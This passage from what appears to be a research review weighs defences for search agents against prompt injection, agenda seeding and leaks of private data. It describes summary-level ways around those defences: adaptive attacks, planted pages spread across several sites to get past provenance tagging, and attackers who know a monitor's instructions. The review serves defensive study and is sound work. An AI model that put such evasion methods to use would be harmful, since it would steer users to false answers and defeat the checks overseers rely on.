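| Restrict tools and outgoing requests | Actions or leaks through blocked tools | The answer is false | The user has to do more of the task |

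The case for the first two limits is based on tracing what each model call reads, so it can't show how many attacks those limits would stop. Jacob and colleagues' method passes on only numbers, true/false values or listed choices. It is a possible compromise for the query writer, but it can't handle a name the developer didn't list. If the developer adds a field for any place name, that field will accept the attacker's invented region as well as "High Plains".

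Experiments on searching agents give only weak support for a low cap on search rounds. Agenda seeding was not clearly more successful with three rounds than with one, and prompt injection in SafeSearch worked less often when agents searched repeatedly. A cap is therefore more reliable for controlling costs than for preventing false answers.

A cap on searches low enough to stop steering would also stop useful research. The *KidnapRAG* attack sometimes worked even without chain-link documents, and that version needs only two searches, the same number as the orogeny question.

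Restricting tools is most useful when an agent can reach private data. A developer could let it search either company files or the web in a given run, but not both. If a task needs both, the agent's queries could still reveal private data. Luo and colleagues describe a method from MosaicLeaks that uses reinforcement learning to penalise queries that reveal more about private files. However, removing detail from a query can make the search less useful.

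### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may fail once attackers know how it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

Few studies of search agents have tested defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed, 14 evaluated a defence, and almost none of those used an adaptive attack. Eight of the 14 relied on prompts or on detecting surface features of the text, which an attacker can often change without giving up the attack. Rai did not test adaptive attacks, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew their monitoring model's instructions might be able to defeat the model.

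Dekel and colleagues ran two adaptive tests. In one, the attacker could read the honest passages and write the planted passage in response to them. In the other, the attacker revised the planted passage after seeing the defended system's answer. Separating the passages still gave lower attack success rates and more correct answers than ordinary attention. However, both tests used a single search, so the attacker could not change a later query.

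Luo and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence against agenda seeding, provenance tagging, which uses the source of each piece of evidence. Unlike prompts telling the agent to verify claims, provenance tagging did not make the research less useful. But an attacker could bypass it by spreading the planted pages across several sites.
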